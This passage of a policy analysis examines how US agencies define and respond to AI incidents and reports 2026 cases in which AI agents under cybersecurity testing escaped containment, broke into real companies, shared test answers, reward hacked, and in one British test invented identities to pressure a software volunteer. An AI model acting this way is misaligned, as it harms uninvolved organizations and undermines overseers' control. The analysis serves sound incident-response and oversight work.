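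Scale AI, which supplies training data, hosted the second exercise. It was closer to the benefits office's situation because it included operators of critical infrastructure who were adding AI to their own systems. Participants tested a draft playbook for sharing information. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises were meant to go beyond conventional incidents and show how companies respond when an AI incident unfolds in several stages. CISA also published the scenarios. Peirce of CNAS later criticized the plan for not calling for joint exercises, and these two would have been an obvious model.

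CISA finished the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, shortly after its end-of-2024 target. CISA credited about 150 specialists from the two exercises and promised to update it regularly. Companies choose whether to report incidents under the playbook.

In the pay slip case, this voluntary route would add little for the benefits office, which already has to report to CISA. The model's developer must also report if its contract with the office makes it a federal technology provider. The route matters more for the developer's private customers. If the same white text had fooled the insurer's assistant a week earlier, this playbook would not have required the insurer or the developer to tell CISA. A voluntary report might have let CISA warn the benefits office in time.

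### No sign of revised response playbooks

As of early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan, CISA does not appear to have published a revised edition of its response playbooks. The latest known edition, from November 2021, has no steps for AI systems and does not require consulting a chief AI officer or CAISI. It is also based on the 2012 version of NIST's guideline, so CISA would have had reason to update it even without the plan.

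The White House also wanted agencies to change their own playbooks to match CISA's, which they cannot do until CISA publishes a new edition. An agency can still add its own steps for AI, but a small one is unlikely to have both the specialists and the time.

CISA has also had trouble with its own preparations. Constantin (2026), in *The US agency that defends federal networks did not have its own*, reports that the agency had to write a playbook during an incident, after a contractor exposed government passwords and keys on the code-sharing site GitHub.

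The closest thing to an update of the 2021 playbooks is the guidance on AI agents that CISA issued with NIST and the NSA in October 2026. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices, from preparing for an incident to reporting it. But the guidance does not change the playbooks, and it mainly covers agents that act outside their users' intent, whereas the benefits office's assistant was following an attacker's instructions.

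## Does the incident language cover failures without an attacker?

In the benefits office example, an AI agent clearing a backlog deletes thousands of genuine records without being attacked. If the White House meant only attacks when it asked agencies to prepare for AI incidents, the deletion is an ordinary IT fault and the plan's three response actions do not apply. If it also meant failures, the revised playbooks should tell the office how to stop the agent, whom to consult and whom to inform. The White House did not define an AI incident, and there are reasonable arguments for both readings.

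### The case for attacks only

The incident passage is the last of three on security. In the first two, the White House named data poisoning, adversarial examples and privacy attacks, all of which require an attacker, so someone reading in order will expect the third to be about responding to the same attacks.

The recommended actions also rely on cybersecurity staff and tools, including agencies' security chiefs, CISA's playbook for malicious activity, and the sharing of vulnerability information.

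The choice of agencies also fits this reading. Defense, Homeland Security and ODNI are to coordinate the third action with OSTP, the National Security Council, OMB and the National Cyber Director, according to the copy of the plan on AGORA. The incident passage does not mention the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Aviation Administration or any other agency that deals with unsafe products and accidents. A policy meant to cover every kind of AI failure would probably need such agencies.

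Journalists mostly read the passage this way. *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes it as being about "better cyber incident response protocols", and CyberScoop and Cybersecurity Dive treat it similarly. This coverage is weak evidence of what the White House meant, because the reporters were summarizing a long document and two of the three outlets specialize in cybersecurity. But many agency security officers probably read the passage the same way.

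### The case for failures as well

The White House gave only one reason for the incident passage, which was to limit the damage to critical services and infrastructure "if systems fail". This wording does not limit the cause of the failure, which could be an attack, a broken sensor or a bad decision by a model. A hospital that loses its scheduling system has to look after its patients whatever the cause. It is unclear whether "systems" means only AI systems.

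The White House also used different terms in the incident passage than in the neighboring ones. The heading on critical infrastructure uses "Cybersecurity", and the action below it refers to "AI-security threat information". The incident passage refers to "AI Incident Response" and "existing incident response doctrine". The government has such doctrine for floods, fires and blackouts as well as for hacking. However, none of the three actions would change the doctrine for floods, fires or blackouts.

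The duty to consult gives the wide reading some support. A chief AI officer is responsible for whether an agency's AI works, and a privacy official has to deal with exposed personal information however it got out. But the pay slip attack showed that a security chief needs both of them in an attack, so the White House may have had only attacks in mind when it listed these officials.

Some commentators combined the two readings. *AI in the Cyber Trenches*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says that "even the most reliable systems can fail" but then describes the plan as dealing with "AI-related cyber events". The White House similarly described a broad problem and chose tools for a narrower one. Those tools are part of a legal system whose existing definition of an incident does not mention attackers.

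### What federal law counts as an incident

Congress enacted the definition in December 2014, as part of a law on the security of federal information. It appears in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* and consists of two tests, either of which is enough:

- The jeopardy test asks whether an occurrence puts the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system at risk, "without lawful authority". The harm can be actual or imminent.
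- The violation test asks whether an occurrence violates the law, or an organization's rules on security or acceptable use, or is about to. Acceptable-use rules set out what people may do with an organization's computers.

Both tests begin with an "occurrence", which is about as neutral a word as Congress could have chosen. Neither requires malice or intent.

Deleting the records easily meets most of the jeopardy test. The statute defines integrity as guarding against "improper" modification or destruction of information, and availability as ensuring "timely and reliable access" to it. Deleting genuine claims is improper whoever does it, and clerks can no longer open the files. It is less clear whether the agent acted "without lawful authority", because the office had given it an account, a task and permission to delete records.

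A lawyer could argue for excluding the case because the agent used only the permissions it had. On this view, the agent made a mistake but did not exceed its authority, like a clerk who deletes the wrong file from her own account. The statute offers some support for this argument, because it describes information security as protection against "unauthorized" access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification and destruction.

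Permission on a computer differs from legal authority. A cleaner with a key to every room has no authority to empty the safe. The office told the agent to delete duplicates, so it authorized no other deletions, even though the software allowed them. The office's managers could not have authorized them anyway, because federal law forbids agencies to destroy records except through approved disposal procedures.

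"Without lawful authority" could also be read more modestly, as excluding only harm that somebody had a right to cause. An administrator who takes a system offline for maintenance reduces its availability, as do police who seize a server under a warrant, and neither is an incident. On that reading, any harm that nobody had the right to cause would count. That might include a burst pipe in the server room, which most security officers would not call an incident.

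The agencies have partly answered the question. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October guidance on agents that act outside their users' intent, quotes both tests in a footnote. It then gives an example of an agent causing a cybersecurity incident by compromising another organization's system "without authorization or direction". The agencies thus accept that an incident can occur without a human attacker. But the agent in their example had no right to enter the system, and they did not address an agent that damages records it had permission to change.

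The argument for including the deleted records seems stronger, because the agent's authority came from its task and the task was limited. It would be weaker if the office had told the agent to "clean up the database", because one could then argue that the agent did what it had authority to do, but did it badly. A precise instruction makes an error less likely and also makes it clear when the agent has exceeded its authority.

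### When an agent breaks a rule

The violation test does not depend on whether someone acted without authority. If an employee breaks a security rule by emailing a claimant's file to the wrong address, the event counts as an incident even if the employee meant no harm. Acceptable-use rules apply mainly to people who are allowed to use a system, so by including violations of those rules, Congress plainly covered more than outside attackers.

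It is less clear whether software can break a rule, because many acceptable-use policies are about what "users" or "employees" may do. If the benefits office's policy says that employees must not delete claims without a supervisor's approval, the agent arguably has not violated it, although the clerk who started the agent may have. The office could remove the doubt by adding limits for its agents to its security policy.

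The test therefore depends on how well an agency has written its rules. If an agent deletes claims, an office that forbids this has an incident, but a careless office with no such rule might not, even if it lost the same records.

The reference to "law", by contrast, is far too broad if read literally. An AI system that underpays claimants might violate benefits law without affecting the security of any data. The definition is in a part of the code about information security, so Congress probably did not mean to count every unlawful payment as a security incident.

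Agencies must report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within one hour. If the deletion meets the legal definition, the benefits office probably has to report it. But the 2021 incident playbook applies only to malicious activity, so the office could have to report the event without a federal playbook for handling it.

Homeland Security has kept the broad definition in its own contracting rules, where *3004.470-2 Definitions* repeats both tests for contractors. CISA, part of the same department, used a narrower definition when it wrote about AI.

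### CISA's narrower definition for AI

CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a voluntary information-sharing guide published in January 2025, contains a definition specific to AI. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, quotes it as the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. The definition keeps the jeopardy test, including the words "without lawful authority", but leaves out the violation test. Under it, an agent that ignores a written limit would not cause an incident unless it also put confidentiality, integrity or availability at risk.

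CISA also narrowed what has to be at risk. The federal statute covers any information or information system. CISA's definition covers the AI system, other systems "enabled and/or created by the AI system", and the information stored on them. If the benefits agent destroyed its own saved notes, the loss would fit CISA's definition. But the claims database may have existed for 20 years before the office bought the agent, so it is hard to say the agent "enabled" it.

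The same limit would probably exclude the break-ins of summer 2026 from CISA's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, because the agents damaged the security of other organizations while their own systems remained intact. The victims still had ordinary cybersecurity incidents under federal law.

The definition was reasonable for its original purpose of encouraging companies to share warnings about attacks on AI. It would be a poor basis for the revised response playbooks, because an agency must respond to damage whether or not the damaged system is an AI system.

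### How NIST interpreted its task

NIST had to interpret the incident passage because the White House had asked it to lead one of the actions. On May 14, 2026, nearly ten months after the plan came out, NIST held a workshop on AI incident management, which it presented as part of its work to carry out the plan. In its invitation, NIST described AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk" and planned to discuss types of incident "beyond cybersecurity".

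M S Raunak, of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and Peter Cihon, of CAISI, gave the first talk after the introduction. They showed the plan's paragraph on incidents and the action assigned to NIST, then proposed two categories of incident. In one, "AI Under Attack", AI is the object of the incident. This category covers AI cybersecurity incidents such as prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft, and attacks through suppliers or the computers that run a model.

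The "Misuse or malfunction" category covers AI-induced incidents, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm without any compromise of the system's own security. Examples of misuse include a criminal who gets a model's help in making a bioweapon and a government that runs cyberattacks through several accounts with an AI company.

The examples of malfunction were:

- hallucinations, in which a model produces false information as though it were true
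- reward hacking and specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal goal it was given in a way that defeats the purpose
- sycophancy, in which a model flatters or agrees with users to the point of encouraging delusions or self-harm
- operational failures where the stakes are high, as in critical infrastructure

The agent that deleted genuine records to clear a backlog would fit under specification gaming if an empty queue satisfied its instructions. NIST staff thus included failures without an attacker before the summer incidents made the subject urgent.

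Read strictly, the two categories leave out some failures that have no attacker. Raunak and Cihon described the first as "adversarial compromise", although the definition they took from CISA does not mention an adversary. They limited the second to harm "aside from compromise of security properties". Suppose the benefits assistant attaches strangers' medical files to a reply because of a simple model error. Confidentiality is lost without an adversary, so the leak fits neither category. NIST presumably meant to treat it as a malfunction, and could close the gap by adding a few words.

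Raunak and Cihon proposed a separate workstream for each category. In one, NIST would update its cybersecurity response practices to deal with attacks on AI. In the other, it would write recommendations on responding to misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm to national security and public safety. That focus could leave out the benefits office again, because few people would call late payments to thousands of families a threat to public safety.

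### Whether failures need a different response

The two NIST speakers also asked whether existing guidance was enough and whether incidents involving AI were any different. The abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) contain some answers.

Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, argued that the usual stages of incident response still apply to AI but that agents make each one harder. Signs of trouble may appear in the model's reasoning, which ordinary alarms do not monitor. Responders have to contain an agent by limiting what it is allowed to do, since cutting off part of a network may not be enough. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an event unless someone saved the necessary information in advance.

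Robert Saul, who runs an Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, likewise saw "the same planning cycle" applied to new assets and new kinds of failure. His examples included data poisoning, prompt injection and "silent drift" in a model's behavior. Drift can happen without an attacker, though he raised it in the session on attacks.

Most of this advice would help with the deleted records. The office would need to withdraw the agent's permission to delete, save its logs and restore a backup, whether an attacker or the agent's own error had caused the loss. The responses differ mainly afterward, when the office has to look for the culprit and check for other intrusions if it was attacked, or change the agent or its task if the agent malfunctioned. Two sets of NIST guidance could therefore share much of their text on containment and evidence.

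Guidance on attacks has also come first for a commercial reason. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) draws on his experience running the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. He argued that companies readily work together on security because it improves everyone's products. Cooperating on accidents is harder, because a company that records them to improve its product also creates evidence for people who want to sue it. McGregor added that governments use so much AI that they have their own interest in collecting reports of its failures. A federal agency could do this for its own systems without waiting for companies to agree.

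Misuse is also hard to categorize. McGregor treats it as a security matter when a developer has put guardrails on a model, because a user who gets a hosted model to comply with a request it is supposed to refuse has bypassed a protection. Without that guardrail, the harm may be identical but there is no security breach. Whether an AI-induced incident counts as a cybersecurity incident can therefore depend on the developer's earlier decision about guardrails.

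### What NIST reported in November

On November 2, 2026, NIST announced Internal Report 8621, its account of the workshop, which more than 400 people attended. According to NIST's bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions". The names and definitions of the two categories in May did not include "unintended actions". NIST may have added the phrase because of the summer's events, but the bulletin gives no reason.

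The bulletin links the work to the plan, which it calls a "federal directive", a stronger term than the plan's own "Recommended Policy Actions". This also means that NIST treated the wide scope as a way of carrying out the White House's instructions, and did not present failures without an attacker as a subject it had added itself.

NIST plans to update Special Publication 800-61, its general incident response guideline, and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare. It also wants to work on monitoring, evidence, information sharing, and the division of responsibility among developers, the organizations that deploy their models, and users. The bulletin does not specify which document will cover malfunctions. Agency response teams will probably see the advice if it goes into SP 800-61, but the benefits office may never read it if NIST puts it only in a resource for developers.

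### In-Q-Tel's broader definition

In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, used a wider definition before the plan. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides for a talk at the same NIST workshop, defines an AI incident as an event that results from "undesirable or unexpected behavior of an AI system" and harms, or could harm, people or property. Incidents can be intentional or unintentional. In-Q-Tel produced the guidebook itself in 2024, so a broad approach to AI incidents was available to federal officials when they wrote the plan.

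The definition is easy to apply to the deleted records because it starts from what the AI system does. The office needs to know only that the agent behaved in a way nobody wanted and did damage. It does not have to determine the agent's legal authority or the exact wording of its security policy.

In 2021, In-Q-Tel and the law firm BNH.AI analyzed 169 incidents that the media reported between 1988 and 2021. According to Brennen's slides, 95% of the incidents had no attacker, which leaves eight or nine that did. In-Q-Tel's list of unintentional causes included unauthorized decisions by a system, user error, discrimination, and data drift, in which the data a model receives gradually stops resembling the data it learned from.

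An agency cannot use the figure to estimate how likely an attack is today. News organizations are more likely to hear about a visible mistake than about an attack that the victim has concealed or never noticed. The sample also predates the release of ChatGPT, which gave attackers many systems that follow instructions in ordinary text. And it counts all incidents equally, so a chatbot's embarrassing reply could count as much as a serious theft. Even so, attacks would make up most incidents only if, for every one In-Q-Tel found, about 18 others were missing from its sample.

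CSET's later paper, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reviews more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identifies six ways harm came about, some intentional and some unintentional. A response plan limited to attacks would leave out a substantial share of the incidents researchers have recorded.

Brennen also gives a practical reason to define incidents without regard to cause. AI systems are so complicated that it can take weeks to find out why something went wrong. In-Q-Tel therefore recommends that every AI system have, before it goes into use, a short-term containment plan that tells staff what to do with the system during those weeks. If an agency had to identify an attacker before it could use its AI playbook, most of the damage might already be done by then.

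### Four events under the different definitions

The definitions give different results for four hypothetical events:

- **Poisoned model:** An attacker plants documents in the training data of the benefits office's model, which then approves any claim containing a certain phrase.
- **False output:** A fraud-detection model wrongly reports that most of the day's claims are forgeries. The payment program automatically stops for a day, as its designers intended it to do in such a case.
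- **Deleted database:** An agent with instructions to remove duplicate records deletes the entire claims database.
- **Misused model:** A man with an ordinary account gets a commercial chatbot to help him forge pay slips, which the developer's terms forbid.

| Event | Federal law, jeopardy test | Federal law, violation test | CISA's 2025 definition | NIST's May 2026 category | In-Q-Tel's definition |
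|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI cybersecurity incident | Yes |
| False output | Uncertain | Only if it broke a rule | Uncertain | AI-induced incident | Yes |
| Deleted database | Probably | Probably | Doubtful | AI-induced incident | Yes |
| Misused model | Not yet | Yes, read literally | No, unless he got past a guardrail | AI-induced incident | Probably |

Everyone would count the poisoned model as an incident, so an agency that prepared only for attacks would be ready for it. The deleted database is the clearest example of how much CISA's definition leaves out, because federal law probably covers it under either test.

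The false output is the hardest case for the legal definition. Nobody has altered the claims, clerks can still open them, and the payment program did what its designers wanted. The program is unavailable for a day, but it is hard to say this happened "without lawful authority". Yet an important service has halted because an AI system failed, which is what the White House said it wanted to prepare for. An agency that only added AI to procedures based on the statute could miss the event closest to the plan's stated purpose.

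The forged pay slips put no system at risk until the man submits them. He has already broken the developer's acceptable-use policy and possibly the law, so his conduct meets the violation test if that test covers a private company's rules. NIST would call this misuse, but its recommendations might not cover such a small fraud because they focus on national security and public safety. In-Q-Tel's definition probably fits because a developer would not want its model to help forge documents, even if the model did just what the man asked.

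In-Q-Tel's definition also has a weakness, because it fits model extraction poorly even though In-Q-Tel included extraction in its list of intentional causes. If a competitor copies a model by asking it thousands of ordinary questions, each answer is correct and expected, so it is difficult to point to any bad behavior by the AI system. An agency would do better to combine a definition based on behavior with one based on security than to replace one with the other.

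### Which reading is better

The wide reading fits the text better. The White House's stated purpose was to limit harm when systems fail, whether or not an attacker caused the failure. A simple explanation for its reliance on security playbooks and security chiefs is that agencies already had them. Federal law also weakens the main argument for the narrow reading, since even the established definition of a cybersecurity incident does not require an attacker.

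But the narrow reading better describes what the actions require. No sentence in the three actions requires CISA to deal with an agent's mistakes. The agency could add steps for prompt injection and data poisoning to its playbooks, require the consultations, and truthfully report that it had done what the White House recommended.

The strongest practical objection to the wide reading is that AI systems make mistakes all the time. If the benefits assistant reads 2,000 documents a day and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 20 errors a day. Nobody could handle each one as an emergency, and CISA would learn little from 20 reports a day from every office with an assistant. This is a reason to set a threshold based on harm, as agencies already do when they separate major incidents from minor ones, but not to exclude the loss of a whole database because no attacker was involved.

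NIST adopted the wide reading in May 2026 and kept it in November. CISA and the NSA adopted it in October, when they and NIST defined a control incident as one that neither an operator nor an attacker had directed. But CISA has not extended its 2021 playbooks to match. As of early December 2026, a civilian agency whose own AI agent destroyed its records would probably have to report the loss to CISA, but would have to work out most of the response itself.

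## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI agent system that carried out the whole intrusion over a weekend. The company did not know who was behind the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had been taking a test.

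Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also broken into real organizations during tests. The developers had asked the models to hack, but only inside a test, and nobody had chosen these organizations as targets.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in another version. The agents were not supposed to have direct access to the internet, but they got out of the test environment and looked for the test's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might have.

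According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. They ran their own programs on 41 production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and had stopped it before announcing it on July 16. On July 19, eight days after the agents first got in, OpenAI received the alert that started its own response. On July 20, its staff connected the alert with Hugging Face's announcement and told Hugging Face. They told the public on July 21.

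OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and others reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

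OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of its incident response had not understood the significance of the messages. Its responders could recognize a compromised server, but agents cooperating to cheat on a test was a problem that required AI researchers. This is a good argument for the plan's recommendation that federal security chiefs consult AI officers.

Hugging Face's responders wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the leading commercial models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. The models' guardrails could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. A federal team could face the same refusals, so the plan's fly-away kits should probably include such a model.

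### Anthropic's models and three organizations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, the model was playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional organization's computers to find a piece of secret information. Irregular, an outside testing company, supplied the environment. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

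Three different models were involved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. In each run it eventually recognized that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model obtained and used. Early in the run it had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
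- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, had found all three by the next day, and began trying to notify the victims on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Some of the break-ins therefore went undetected for up to three months, and might have stayed undetected if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. Anthropic did not say whether it had told any government.

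### Meta and Google

Irregular was also running the tests in which models from Meta and Google broke into other companies. On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta said Irregular had given the model internet access by mistake, according to a Reuters story in The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The victim remains unnamed. Mann identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* and cites a source who said it had also changed the victim's internal systems.

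Google's three incidents happened in May, but the company confirmed them only on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes another capture-the-flag exercise, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems and stopped once it had identified them as real. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

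Google said it had contacted the companies but did not say when. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026), Google stayed silent for months. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the "relevant labs" in late July. If Google first learned of the incidents then, it had been unaware of them for two months and then waited about seven weeks to tell the public.

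Irregular also confirmed that the same security issues lay behind the Google incidents and those at other developers. The seven break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google are weaker evidence of a general pattern than they look, because one company's faulty setup made them possible. There could be fewer than seven victims, since Anthropic also described a fictional target that shared its name with a real company, and it may have been the same company.

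### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported its own case on August 4. Its *Incident Report* (2026) confirms news reports that agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the agents did not break out of a closed environment. But some acted against real people. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no real harm, though it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

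The unsanctioned actions began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing its report.

Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. That is nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%), compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (about 3%). These rates are not reliable estimates of how often the models misbehave. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Some runs also had a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task.

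Anthropic's review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was about one in 12, but the two rates are hard to compare because AISI also counted failed attempts and gave every agent an open connection and a very hard task.

| Whose test | When it happened | Who noticed | When the victim heard | When the public heard | When a government heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
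| OpenAI | July 11–13 | Hugging Face by July 16; OpenAI on July 19–20 | It already knew of the intrusion; OpenAI identified itself on July 20 | July 16 and 21 | By July 16, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic, July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 | Not stated |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August 5 | Unclear |
| Google | May | Unclear; Irregular told the labs in late July | Unclear | September 18 | Unclear |
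| AISI | July 25–28 | AISI, July 28 | GitHub before August 4 | August 4 | July 28, in Britain |

### Confirmed and suspected cases

The confirmed break-ins in the table affected about eight organizations, and developers have also confirmed a few smaller incidents. The day before its Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI described a model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI later said that its agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face incident, and into a few more during other tests. On August 4 it disclosed two more incidents. In one, a model broke into a real website, according to Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026).

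There are far more suspected cases. In early September, Reuters documented thousands of agents that had used an abandoned German wiki to exchange answers to a timed test. Researchers believe the agents were OpenAI's. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers then searched for other such sites. They had found at least 12 by September 9, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).

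These findings rest on traces the agents left, and outsiders cannot easily prove whose agents they were. The findings also describe a different kind of event, since an agent that writes on a public wiki has got past its operator's limits but may not have broken into anything.

Many of the developers' own researchers consider it possible that an even larger number of similar escapes, hundreds or even thousands, happened over the summer, Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* for CyberScoop. That is an estimate of what their monitoring could have missed, and nobody has confirmed that many. Some of the cases may be minor. When Reuters learned in July that OpenAI had found more breaches of containment, one source said that they were limited and that no agent was believed to have left OpenAI's own network, according to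 CTech. Reuters could not establish how many breaches there were, according to its report in Insurance Journal (2026).

### Faulty tests or misbehaving agents

People who have studied the incidents disagree about what caused them. Many security specialists blame the tests. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that some specialists at the Black Hat security conference in August said agents had been leaving their test environments for years, and that it was surprising the labs could not see it happening. Experts in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) argue that established security controls can largely contain the problem. A critic in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* said that an AI system will hack if someone asks it to.

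Anthropic similarly called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models were doing what it had asked and had reason to think that their targets were simulated. The company has an interest in this explanation, since a network setting is easier to fix than a model. But it also published evidence against the explanation, reporting that Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing that its target was real.

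Others put more weight on what the agents did. The Institute for Security and Technology stresses that nobody had authorized the actions, and its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the incidents at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control. AISI wrote that it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. OpenAI described its own case as misaligned behavior, though in a rare combination of circumstances.

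Both sides can be right because they are explaining different things. Suppose a company hires someone to test the locks on its office but gives him the wrong address. He breaks into a family's house and keeps searching for the company's safe even after seeing children's toys on the floor. The wrong address explains why he was in the house, but not why he stayed. The company should check the addresses it gives out and also stop hiring him.

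In the Anthropic incidents, all three models had an internet connection that they should not have had, but only one stopped when it realized that its target was real. The faulty connection therefore cannot explain the difference. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled experiment, and the models were also working on different exercises.

In OpenAI's case, a wrong address is a poor comparison because the agents made the opening themselves, but the design of the test still mattered. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that the agents discussed in their messages to one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The agents mostly sought outside help when solving a task honestly seemed impossible.

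The agents had also learned in training that cheating could work. OpenAI found that its research model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating during training, and that the cheating became more common as training went on. NIST staff had listed this behavior, known as reward hacking, as a malfunction in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than 100-fold. A better setup can therefore change how an agent behaves as well as what it can reach. But the result is only partly reassuring, because the original agents made so many attempts that even a hundredth of them could include a successful one.

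An agency that runs agents should therefore close off what an agent does not need and also assume that the agent may look for another way when its task is impossible. In the benefits office, an agent instructed to complete every claim by Friday might meet a claim with a missing form that nobody can supply. The office should give it an acceptable way to fail, such as passing the claim to a clerk.

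### One break-in under the legal definition

In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 took a company's credentials and reached its production data without authorization. That meets the jeopardy test in federal law, so the company had a cybersecurity incident regardless of the dispute over its cause.

If the victim had been the benefits office, it would have had to report the break-in to CISA. The 2021 playbook would probably have applied too, although it covers only malicious activity, because a victim cannot see an intruder's motives. Hugging Face's responders assumed the agents belonged to an attacker and had no reason to think otherwise. The greater difficulty is that an agency cannot report a break-in it hasn't noticed, and the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

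The definition fits Anthropic's situation badly. The model ran on separate computers without access to the company's sensitive systems or customer data. Nothing leaked from Anthropic, nobody altered its data, and its services kept working, so a security officer who asked the usual questions about the company's own systems would have found no incident.

An agency's duties under the statute concern the information and systems it is responsible for, and the damage was on someone else's systems. A lawyer could still argue that the event was an incident wherever it started, because the statute refers to information systems in general.

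The violation test, which covers broken laws and rules, is inconclusive too. Anthropic had set the model no limits on where to look for the flag, so it is hard to name a company rule that the model broke. It is also uncertain whether the model broke the law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, depends largely on intent, and no person intended this break-in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) says that existing law may not provide a clear answer.

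OpenAI's position was different because its agents also attacked OpenAI. They read 956 secrets, such as credentials, stored in its internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI therefore had an ordinary cybersecurity incident of its own, which led it to discover the break-in at Hugging Face. The July 19 alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's network that had played no part in that break-in. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, its security tools might not have detected anything.

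A definition based only on whether an organization's own systems are safe can thus miss harm that its agent does to others, as it would if a federal agency's agent broke into a contractor's network. In October, federal agencies introduced the term "control incident", which covers such cases from the perspective of the agent's operator.

### The federal response

The government probably first learned of the OpenAI incident from Hugging Face, which had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by July 16, four days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Hugging Face did not name the agencies it told. The plan did not require AI developers to report such events.

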